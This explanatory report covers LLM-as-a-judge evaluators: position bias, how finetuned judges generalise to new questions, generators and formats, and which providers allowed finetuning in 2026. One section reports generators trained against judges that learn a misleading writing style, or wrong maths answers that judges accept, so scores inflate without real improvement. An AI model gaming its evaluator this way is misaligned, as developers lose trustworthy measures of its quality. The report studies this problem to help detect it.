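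Qwen3-4B, a newer general model with half the parameters, matched the best of these trained judges, Skywork-Critic-8B, on the easy set and beat it on the hard one. Prompting could also help. IPI fell by 16.1% when Feng and colleagues had a judge write its grading criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair.

In a sample of 50 questions, human graders scored 0.145 on easy questions and 0.332 on hard ones. But a different person saw each order, so these figures mostly measure disagreement between people. They don't show that a single person would be less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

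Sage also counts how many of the 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to produce a coherent ranking of the six answers. For M-Prometheus-3B on the easy set, the average was 3.74. Its IPI of 0.245 means that about 3.68 pairs per question had conflicting verdicts, and each of those needs at least one change. Almost all of its incoherence therefore came from verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, and very little came from circular preferences among three or more answers.

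Qian and colleagues concluded that most specialised judges suffer from position bias, which seems to contradict Sage. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the judges they tested kept the same preference after the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | Type | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 88.5 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | General | 91.7 | 72.0 |
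| CompassJudger-2-7B | Finetuned | 93.5 | 75.2 |
| Self-Taught-Eval-70B | Finetuned | 89.7 | 70.5 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Finetuned | 92.7 | 79.4 |
| JudgePanel-14B | Finetuned | 92.4 | 82.6 |

The two findings are compatible because Sage shows how much training improved a judge, while Qian and colleagues report how much inconsistency remained. Even after its large improvement, M-Prometheus-3B gave conflicting verdicts on about a quarter of Sage's easy pairs. The difficulty of the pairs also matters, since the trained judges in the second table changed their preference on 6 to 10% of RewardBench pairs but 17 to 30% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. They were still about as consistent as the two general models, or more so, although CompassJudger-2 and JudgePanel are much smaller. The newest prompted judges, such as GPT-6, do far better than either group.

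Neither study shows whether finetuning reduces length bias. A judge that always chose the longer answer would give the same verdict in both orders, so it would get a perfect IPI of zero. Training on swapped examples corrects for order bias, but correcting for length bias requires pairs where developers know the shorter answer is at least as good. If the people or the teacher model that labelled the data preferred longer answers, the judge will probably learn to prefer them too.

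Self-preference is also hard to remove by finetuning. A judge that only grades has no answers of its own to favour, but it can still favour models that learned from the same teacher, a form of preference leakage.

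## Does a finetuned judge work on questions and models it was not trained on?

A finetuned judge usually works on questions and models it was not trained on, though less well than on familiar ones. In controlled tests, finetuned judges kept most of their lead over their base models when the questions were new or the answers came from newer models. Changing the grading format lowers performance much more. A judge trained only to score single answers may do worse than guessing when it has to choose between two.

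### Four early judges on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues tested PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on one another's test sets. All four judges date from 2023, so the results are better evidence of how finetuning can fail than of how well a judge built today would do. PandaLM and JudgeLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score a single answer, and Auto-J to do both.

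The first three columns of the table give the percentage of correct verdicts on pairs of answers. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's scores and the intended scores on Prometheus's test, where the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
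| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| GPT-4 (prompted) | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (prompted) | 79.2 | 76.0 | 57.0 | 0.734 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own test, but on PandaLM's it was right only 29.0% of the time, which is worse than picking at random among the three possible verdicts. Much of this failure came from asking it to compare two answers directly. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, its accuracy rose to 45.3% on PandaLM's test and from 24.6% to 54.2% on JudgeLM's.

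Judges trained to compare answers mostly did better on one another's pairwise tests. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM, and Auto-J beat PandaLM by three points, perhaps because it was finetuned from a larger and newer model. PandaLM did worst of the three, scoring 16 points below JudgeLM on JudgeLM's test, but its teacher, GPT-3.5, also scored only 72.6% there. On Prometheus's test, which required scoring single answers, JudgeLM and PandaLM did badly, while Auto-J, which had been trained to score answers, did better.

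None of the four finetuned judges did well on MT-Bench, a test built from multi-turn conversations. They were trained only on single exchanges and scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, while GPT-4 scored 66.9%. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight general model with no training as a judge, nearly matched GPT-4 on every test in the table except JudgeLM's test, whose labels came from GPT-4.

### Polished wrong answers and single criteria

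Huang and colleagues also used LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which only one answer does what the user asked. Four of its five parts are adversarial: the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. The finetuned judges chose correctly on 16.5% to 46.8% of the adversarial pairs, depending on the judge and the part, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the finetuned judges seem to have followed surface quality instead of checking whether the answer did what the user asked. On the part that is not adversarial, the best finetuned judge scored 70.0% and GPT-4 scored 93.5%.

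A user may also want a judge to check only one thing, such as factual accuracy. HaluEval tests whether a judge can spot invented facts in answers, summaries and dialogue. Auto-J scored 53% to 63% on it and Prometheus 45% to 51%, while GPT-4 scored 72% to 85%. Auto-J and Prometheus give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and they did badly even though Huang and colleagues searched for the cut-off that best separated yes from no.

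Rewriting the prompt to name the criterion usually made little difference. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, Auto-J scored 58.3% with a prompt about factual accuracy and 59.6% with its usual prompt. Prometheus did slightly worse with the specific prompt in every test, even though Kim and colleagues had designed Prometheus for custom rubrics. Huang and colleagues concluded that both judges had lost the general ability to follow instructions, but this doesn't fit their result on SALAD-Bench, a safety test, where the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

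They also tried two standard ways of improving a prompted model. Asking for reasoning before the verdict had no effect on JudgeLM or PandaLM, which kept to the output format they had learned. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. But worked examples also cut GPT-4's accuracy on that test, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so this result is weak evidence that finetuning caused JudgeLM's drop.

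### The classifier explanation

Huang and colleagues think all these failures occur because a finetuned judge is in effect a classifier. They argue that after training on one task with one fixed prompt, the model no longer makes much use of the instructions.

Their main evidence is that DeBERTa, which is about a twentieth the size of Vicuna, scored about the same as Vicuna on PandaLM's test (72.3% against 72.4%) and Prometheus's (0.835 against 0.826), as it had on JudgeLM's. It fell behind only on Auto-J's test, where many of the texts were probably too long for it. If grading these tests used Vicuna's broader abilities, Vicuna should have done clearly better.

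DeBERTa and the two versions of Vicuna also made similar mistakes, most likely because they had learned the same patterns from the same examples. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another but only at about 0.83 to 0.85 with the intended scores.

This is good evidence that a simple classifier can pass the tests used for early judges, but weaker evidence that finetuning must turn a larger model into one. A large model could learn the same shortcuts from training data that rewards them and still learn something more general from better data.

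Adding explanations to the training data did not help JudgeLM generalize. Huang and colleagues trained three versions of it and tested them on SALAD-Bench, which none of them had trained for. The version trained on verdicts alone scored 85.6%. The version that also trained on the original explanations scored 75.2%, and the version that instead used explanations written by o1, a much stronger reasoning model, scored 72.4%. Explanations did help JudgePanel in 2026, but its developers used a newer base model and recorded whole discussions between several strong models.

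### Sending uncertain cases to GPT-4

A team could keep a finetuned judge for familiar cases and pass the others to a stronger model. In their preprint, Huang and colleagues proposed doing this with a measure of the judge's uncertainty, which they calculated from the probabilities behind each verdict:

H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜᵥ log pₜᵥ

T is the number of tokens in the judge's output, and pₜᵥ is the probability that the judge gave to token v at position t. A position adds 0.69 to the inner sum if the judge's probability is split evenly between two tokens, and 0.06 if it is split 99% to 1%. Huang and colleagues then subtracted the base model's H for the same text to isolate the confidence that came from finetuning, although H alone worked about as well.

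Sending the least certain half of the cases to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average accuracy across SALAD-Bench and the three pairwise tests in the table from 69.7% to 77.5%. That is close to GPT-4's 78.9%, at half the cost of using GPT-4 throughout. Sending a random half would have produced about 74.3%, so choosing cases by uncertainty added roughly three points.

The method works only if the judge is less certain when it is wrong. Huang and colleagues didn't test it on LLMBar, where a judge may be confident that a polished wrong answer is the better one. They left the method out of the published version of the paper.

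### Newer judges

By 2026 the best finetuned judges transferred much better, but many still did well on one test and poorly on another. Qian and colleagues compared their own judge, JudgePanel, with eight others on four tests. The table shows some of the results as percentage accuracy. PPE is a collection of about 16,000 human preferences in several languages.

| Model | Type | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
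|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 63.1 | 84.5 | 73.6 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | General, trained to reason | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 42.9 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Finetuned | 55.8 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 37.3 |
| Self-Taught-Eval-70B | Finetuned | 63.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 41.7 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Finetuned | 65.8 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 40.5 |
| JudgePanel-14B | Finetuned | 74.5 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 45.6 |

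The two finetuned judges with 70 billion parameters beat Llama-3.3-70B by six points on RewardBench. Their lead was under three points on the other three tests, and Skywork-Critic scored below Llama on PPE. ArmoRM beat Llama on RewardBench but scored below it on the other three. A team that chose a judge by its RewardBench score would have expected a much bigger improvement than it got on the other tests.

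JudgePanel came first on all four tests, even though its training data shared no questions or answers with any of them, so finetuning does not always produce a narrow classifier. DeepSeek-R1-70B beat the other eight finetuned judges on every test except RewardBench.

Finetuned judges can still struggle with formats they were not trained on. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (March 2026) found that Prometheus 2 scored lower on average than a prompted Qwen2.5 7B, as the four harm detectors had. Prometheus 2's developers designed it to accept any criteria, but it did worse than Qwen in every category except detecting personal information. Biskupski and Kleber, who ran the study, suspect that it did poorly because they asked for a binary verdict, which it had not been trained to give, or because it relied on reference answers, which were missing. It also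 gave odd results with any prompt other than its developers' own.

Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested a change of format more directly. They trained a general Qwen3 model on six tasks that each involved judging a single image, such as deciding whether it is safe or matches its description. They then asked the model to choose between two images on the same criteria.

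| Judge | Safety, one image | Safety, choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Supervised finetuning | 89.5 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 |

Scores are F1 averaged over the two possible verdicts. Supervised finetuning gave the best result on the familiar format and the worst on the new one, where the judge scored far below its base model. Prometheus failed in the same way in 2023, with a much weaker base model. The judge trained with reinforcement learning avoided this failure. It also wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, while the supervised judge had learned to give labels directly, so the reasoning may explain some of the difference. On matching images to descriptions, the scores in the new format differed little: 59.4 without finetuning, 55.8 with supervised finetuning and 60.6 with reinforcement learning.

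### Do prompted judges transfer better?

A prompted judge has no judge training data to overfit, and the strongest ones seem to transfer well. *RankJudge* (2026) tested current general models as judges on pairs of conversations in several domains and found that the models' ranking stayed broadly the same across domains. This makes it fairly safe to choose a judge by its results in one domain and use it in another, although the ranking can stay the same even if every judge is less accurate in the new domain.

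Smaller prompted judges are less dependable. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, the best small models correctly judged 92% to 97% of maths answers but only 76% to 80% of answers to HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations. The gap between maths and general reasoning was under 10 points in some model families and nearly 40 in others. None of these models had been trained as judges, so when a finetuned judge does worse on a new subject, the weakness may come from its base model.

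Prompts can also fit a small sample too closely. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adjusted a judge's prompt on a small subset of the data until the judge's labels exactly matched the human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, they matched 51.9% of the time on the full set.

### Separating new questions from new answers

When a judge moves to someone else's test, the questions, the generators, the prompt and the labelling all change together. Singh and colleagues designed their experiments to change one thing at a time. They describe a pairwise judge's input as drawn from two distributions:

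X = Q × R × R

Q is the distribution of questions and R is the distribution of responses. R appears twice because the judge is given two responses. Q shifts when users ask about new subjects or harder problems, and R shifts when someone releases a new model that generates responses.

Singh and colleagues simulated the release of better generators with nine models, four weak and mostly older and five strong. Each model answered every question 20 times. On the olympiad-style maths problems, the weak models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the strong ones 42% to 50%. Any cutoff between 26% and 42% would therefore have produced the same two groups.

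The judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, trained with supervised finetuning, DPO or both. Each judge was trained on answers from either weak or strong generators, and each maths training set had about 70,000 pairs. No judge was trained on answers from its own base model. The weak and strong sets used the same questions, so their questions were equally difficult.

Let A(t, e) be the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on answers from group t when it grades answers from group e to unseen questions. The table gives each metric and its range, in percentage points, across judges and training methods. The results for MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test, cover only Ministral and Mistral.

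| Metric | Formula | Maths | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak) | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong) | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak) | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| CompatibilityShift | A(strong, weak) − A(strong, strong) | −3.4 to +1.9 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
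| QuestionGen | Accuracy on unseen questions − accuracy on seen questions | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.2 |

FutureProof measures how a judge's accuracy changes when the generators improve and the judge stays the same. Every judge became less accurate. RefreshAdvantage measures how much accuracy a judge gains on strong answers from being trained on strong answers instead of weak ones, and it was positive for every judge. The next table shows the accuracies used to calculate both measures for the maths judges trained with supervised finetuning and DPO together.

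| Judge | No finetuning, weak answers | No finetuning, strong answers | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 | 38.0 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

Mistral-24B dropped the most, from 71.4% on weak answers to 65.2% on strong ones. Ministral-8B gained the most from new training data, rising from 53.3% to 60.9% on strong answers.

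Models without finetuning also did worse on answers from strong generators, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, presumably because those generators' mistakes are harder to spot. Their average loss was about 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 points for the nine finetuned maths judges. FutureProof therefore mostly measures how hard the new answers are, and gives little sign that finetuned judges lose more points than other models.

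RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that old training data makes a judge less accurate, because it compares two judges on the same answers. The advantage averaged about four points, which is useful but small compared with what the outdated judges had already gained from finetuning. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 27.8% of strong pairs before finetuning and 55.3% after finetuning only on weak answers, so most of its skill carried over to the newer generators.

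A judge trained on strong answers can also grade older models' answers. BackCompatibility shows that it did about as well on weak answers as a judge trained on them, and sometimes better. The judges still specialised somewhat. Models without finetuning graded weak answers better than strong ones, but eight of the nine maths judges trained on strong answers graded weak answers worse than strong ones.

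### New questions

Finetuned judges lose more accuracy on new questions than on answers from new generators. Mistral-24B, trained on strong answers with both methods, judged 81.3% of the pairs correctly when it graded new answers to its training questions. On unseen questions it judged 71.1% correctly, a drop of 10.2 points.

Training caused almost all of this gap. Without finetuning, the models' scores on the two sets of questions differed by at most 1.7 points. The judges had probably memorised something about the training questions.

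A judge with a large gap can still do better than other judges on new questions. The Mistral judge that lost 10.2 points was also the most accurate of the maths judges on strong answers to unseen questions. Judges trained only with supervised finetuning lost at most 4.7 points, but they had learned much less, and the best of them was right on only 47.7% of the same unseen pairs. Still, testing a judge like the Mistral one only on its training questions would overestimate its accuracy on new questions by ten points.

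The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge and less on long reasoning. In both datasets, though, the unseen questions came from the same collection as the seen ones. The experiments don't measure the effect of a much larger change, such as using a maths judge to grade legal arguments.

### Training a generator against the judge

Training a generator on a judge's scores can also change its answers, because the generator can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as it can with a verifier's. If the judge overrates confident answers, for example, the generator's answers will become more confident whether or not they are right. Over time, they may look less like the answers the judge was trained on, and the judge's scores can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving.

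In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this inflation by treating the scores of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. This model labelled the training data for several smaller judges and later scored the generators trained against them. When the small judge gave scores without reasoning, the generator's score from that judge kept rising while its score from gpt-oss-120b started to fall.

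Having judges reason before scoring did not solve the problem. Generators trained against these judges also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b, but Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the generators had learned a way of writing that misled gpt-oss-120b too. The same way of writing also misled GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a public benchmark. Since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 are prompted judges, the weakness isn't specific to finetuning, and a high score from a second judge does not prove that a generator has improved.

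On a fixed set of answers, the finetuned judges that reasoned agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more than those that didn't, so an ordinary test of the judges would not have predicted any of these results.

Inflated scores are easier to detect in mathematics because the true answers are known. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which models were trained on GSM8K problems and a judge without reference answers graded their answers. The judge passed more and more of the answers, but their accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families also accepted the same wrong answers. Developers who train against a judge therefore need a check that doesn't depend on a similar model, such as reference answers or a sample of human verdicts.

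### Broader data and further training

The simplest way to prepare a judge for new generators is to train it on answers from many different ones, so that it is less likely to rely on one generator's habits. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) used 12 generators, ranging from small open models to GPT-4.1, and varied both the prompts and the amount of randomness in the answers. For tasks in which a model calls external tools, the training data included correct outputs with common errors inserted, such as a missing argument.

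Training on more tasks can also help. A supervised judge trained on all six of Wu and colleagues' image tasks beat the single-task judges on four of them. But every task used one image at a time, and the combined judge failed when it had to choose between two images. Adding tasks doesn't prepare a judge for a new format unless the training data varies the format too.

Developers can also update an existing judge instead of training a new one. Singh and colleagues further trained the maths judges that had learned from weak answers through DPO, this time on strong answers. The table shows their accuracy on strong answers to unseen questions.

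| Judge | Trained on weak answers | Then trained further on strong answers | Trained on strong answers from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Further training closed about half of the accuracy gap between further training and starting again for Llama, and little or none of it for the other two models. This is evidence against Singh and colleagues' conclusion that further training removes most of the advantage of starting again. However, further training used only one pass through the data, compared with three for starting again, so a longer update might have done better.

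Qian and colleagues had more success adapting a judge to a new domain. For each of their four tests, they collected 200 to 500 labelled examples from related datasets and had their panel of strong models write a discussion of each one. They then trained JudgePanel on the discussions with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.9% on JudgeBench, from 87.5% to 90.0% on RM-Bench, and by one to two points on the other two tests. Even 200 examples helped, and going beyond 500 added little. JudgePanel was already the most accurate judge on all four tests before this step, so a weaker judge might gain more or less.

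## Which models can be finetuned, and by whom?

Anyone with the hardware can finetune an open-weight model, but the public cannot finetune the strongest closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Access to closed models has narrowed since 2024, when Freedman named the lack of access as an obstacle. OpenAI is closing its finetuning service, Amazon has retired the only Claude model its customers could finetune, and Google offers finetuning only for its smaller models. These restrictions make outsiders' judges weaker than they might be, but explain little of why people train so few.

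The table shows the position in December 2026. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, so it has a separate row.

| Provider | Closed models open to finetuning | Who can start a new job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Recent users of the service, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, some smaller versions, and o4-mini | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
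| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Any customer |
| Anthropic | None | Nobody |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite and some older Nova models | Any customer |

### OpenAI

OpenAI used to make it easy to finetune a closed model as a judge. LlamaIndex's tutorial *Knowledge Distillation For Fine-Tuning A GPT-3.5 Judge (Correctness)*, run in November 2023, needed only about eleven minutes of training. GPT-4 compared 79 answers about the history of various cities with reference answers and scored them from 1 to 5. OpenAI's service then trained GPT-3.5 on those verdicts. On 44 new answers, the finetuned judge's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.87 for GPT-3.5 without finetuning. The test was tiny, and it measured how well the judge matched GPT-4, not how often it was right. But any paying customer could have done the same several months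 before Freedman asked why finetuned judges were so rare.

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its finetuning service to organisations that had never used it. Since 2 July, an organisation can start a new finetuning job only if it has run a finetuned model in the past 60 days. From 6 January 2027, no organisation can start one.

Existing finetuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down the models they were built on. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027, so a team that finetunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day can use the resulting judge for eight days. OpenAI announced these shutdowns three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models.

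After 14 January, OpenAI's own service doesn't seem to have any finetunable model left. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, users wrote that supervised finetuning was limited to versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning to o4-mini, which was due to shut down in 2026. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest version, was due to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI never listed GPT-5 as finetunable in its public guides, and will shut it down on 11 December. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so a large company could perhaps keep its judge running by private agreement.

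OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting has become cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses now need finetuning. Two customers, neither with inside knowledge, suspected other motives. One in the same forum thread thought OpenAI was short of computing power, and another, in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, thought it might be saving money.

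The official reason is plausible for judges. Finetuning helped early judges partly by teaching them to return a verdict in the right format, which newer models can do from instructions. But a fall in demand is weak evidence that finetuning has lost its value, because OpenAI's customers could not finetune the newer models. They had to choose between a finetuned GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and a prompted GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Many would have chosen GPT-5.5 even if finetuning could have improved it.

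Microsoft's customers have a little longer. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to let customers who had already finetuned GPT-4.1 train new versions until at least 14 April 2027 and run them until 14 October 2027. Everyone else would lose the option to finetune it when the base model retired in October 2026. The newest OpenAI model listed in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* is GPT-5, which is available only for reinforcement learning in a private preview.

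### Google, Anthropic and Amazon

Google has been extending access to finetuning. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised finetuning became generally available on 19 October 2026 for three smaller or older models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite) and on 20 November for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Two of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, also support reinforcement learning, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. The customer supplies prompts and a function that scores each output. For a judge, that function could check whether the judge's verdict matches a known one. Customers can also start from a model that has already had supervised finetuning, as JudgePanel's developers did, and can train the model to reason at length before it answers.

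Google has still not announced finetuning for its strongest models. It released four Gemini 4 models to cloud customers between 13 October and 18 November, and none of their release notes mentions finetuning. The October announcement of finetuning for Gemini 3 also leaves out the larger Pro line, although customers could finetune Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a post on a Google forum, a customer who ran finetuned versions of 2.5 Pro in a commercial service asked how to plan a move when no Gemini 3 model could yet be finetuned. A later post, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, gives 17 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the base model. Finetuning for the three Gemini 3 models became generally available two days later, and customers with a finetuned Pro model would have had to switch to a smaller Flash model or go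 back to prompting.

A Flash model may be good enough for grading. A prompted Gemini 3.6 Flash beat the older trained metrics in the 2026 translation evaluation, and customers can now finetune a newer model from the Flash line.

Anthropic's models are the hardest to finetune. In *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, the company announced finetuning for one model through Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) platform for running and customising models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) records that the option left preview in November 2024, in a single US region. Claude 3 Haiku was then eight months old and the smallest model in its family, and Anthropic had already released the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

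In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku. But according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the model had become "Legacy" in that region on 10 March and would shut down there on 10 September. Legacy status rules out new finetuning jobs. Sawers wrote in May that companies could still finetune Claude through Amazon, but by then they could not start new jobs.

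Amazon does let customers finetune several of its own Nova models.

### Open-weight models

A team can train a judge without permission from any of these companies. It can download an open-weight model and finetune it on its own hardware, or pay someone else to run the training.

Hosted training has become much easier to get. In March 2026 Amazon added 12 open-weight models to a finetuning service that handles all the hardware (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Customers can use supervised finetuning, DPO or reinforcement learning, the main methods for training a judge that writes its verdicts. The 12 models include Qwen3 14B, the base of JudgePanel, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Liu and colleagues used as their reference judge. A team could therefore repeat much of JudgePanel's training without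 owning a graphics card.

Other services offer smaller selections. A month earlier, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) announced reinforcement learning for GPT-OSS and Qwen models, and its *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers several sizes of Gemma 4, the successor to the model that the translation metric MetricX-25 is based on. Microsoft offers four open-weight models, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B. Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, gives customers more control because they write their own training procedure, which the company runs, and can download the resulting weights.

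How much a judge loses by starting from an open-weight model depends on the task. The best open-weight models are generally some months behind the best closed ones, but this gap makes little difference when the judge has a reference answer. On both parts of VerifyBench, a prompted gpt-oss-120b came within three points of the newer closed model GPT-5.4-Mini, and CoSineVerifier, a finetuned open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters, beat both models.

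The gap was wider when the judge had to work out the answer itself. In the early 2025 results on JudgeBench, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored about eight points lower than the closed o3-mini. Both models are old, and GPT-5.4-Mini is not the strongest closed model, so neither comparison measures the full gap today.

The open-weight models that do best as prompted judges are often too large for most teams to train. For example, Tencent graded its translations with Qwen3.5-397B. At two bytes per weight, that model's weights alone take up almost 800 gigabytes, several times the memory of a typical high-end graphics card. Most finetuned judges have between 3 and 70 billion parameters, so a finetuned judge is usually smaller than the best open-weight model and older than the best closed one.

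### Contract terms

A team that finetunes an open-weight model may still need a stronger model to label its training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models. It is unclear whether a judge competes with a general chatbot, since it only evaluates answers. A general-purpose judge that writes long critiques and is sold to other companies is closer to a competing product than a small classifier that one hospital uses internally.

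Developers trained the four early judges on the output of OpenAI's models despite these terms, and published the results. A company with lawyers may be more cautious than a university group.

OpenAI also permitted developers to train its smaller models on good outputs from its larger ones. Its guide to supervised finetuning describes how to do this, and LlamaIndex trained GPT-3.5 on outputs from GPT-4. That option ends when OpenAI closes its finetuning service. The alternative is an open-weight teacher with a permissive licence, such as gpt-oss-120b, whose verdicts Liu and colleagues used to train their judges. Training on known answers or human labels avoids the problem altogether.

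### Screening of training data

A judge that detects harmful answers needs harmful answers in its training data. For example, a judge meant to flag instructions for making a weapon must be trained on such instructions, labeled "harmful". An automatic filter can misclassify that dataset as an attempt to train a dangerous model.

Providers of closed models screen for such attempts. When OpenAI first let customers finetune GPT-3.5, in 2023, it ran their training data through its moderation system. According to Microsoft's guide, when a customer pauses a training job, the partly trained model becomes available only after safety evaluations. These evaluations should be less of a problem for a judge than data screening, because a model that has learned to answer only "safe" or "harmful" is unlikely to produce anything dangerous. It might still fail a test that expects a polite refusal.

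It is unclear how often these checks block a legitimate judge, but Biskupski and Kleber's experience suggests that the problem is real. They wanted to use three OpenAI reasoning models as prompted judges, but content filters blocked the inputs. Filters on a hosted service can therefore interfere with both prompted and finetuned judges. A team that trains an open-weight model on its own hardware doesn't have to pass these filters. Meta, for example, had complete control of the model when it trained Llama Guard.

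### Token probabilities

Some methods need the probabilities behind a judge's verdict as well as the verdict. Papadatos and Freedman used these probabilities to measure Llama-2's preference for the letter B, and Huang and colleagues used them to decide which cases to send to GPT-4.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every possible token. Closed services often return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or none at all. Those few are enough for a judge with two possible verdicts if both are among them, but a team can't use them to calculate Huang and colleagues' uncertainty measure exactly, because it adds up terms for every token in the vocabulary. Without any probabilities, a team can ask for the same verdict many times and count the answers, which takes longer and gives only an estimate.

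Hosted finetuning also restricts the design of the judge. Microsoft's service, for example, requires training data formatted as conversations, so the model learns to write text. Most reward models can't be trained on such a service because they use a classification head, which needs access to the model's internal activations.

### Retirement and reproducibility

Researchers need to be able to rerun the same judge to check a published result or compare a new model with older ones. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 model behind the TruthfulQA judge, everyone who had used that judge lost the ability to run it again. AllenAI's replacements run on downloadable weights, so no company can withdraw them in the same way.

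The same thing will keep happening to judges built on closed models. LlamaIndex's judge was finetuned from a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. A post in *Model gpt-4-0613 Not Available For Fine-Tuning* gives that version's shutdown date as 13 September 2024, less than a year after the tutorial's training run, so nobody can train that judge again. Inactivity rules are also awkward for a judge that a team uses only occasionally. Microsoft deletes the running copy of a finetuned model after 15 days without use, though the customer can start a new one. On Bedrock, customers may lose access to a Legacy model entirely after 15 days without using it.

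Teams that host an open-weight model with a cloud company still face these interruptions, but they can recover more easily. In June 2026 Amazon listed seven Llama models as finetunable on Bedrock. By the end of September it had retired four and closed the other three to new jobs. A team that kept its training data could download the same Llama weights and train the judge again somewhere else. The new judge would not be identical to the old one, but it would be much closer than any replacement a former Claude 3 Haiku customer could build.

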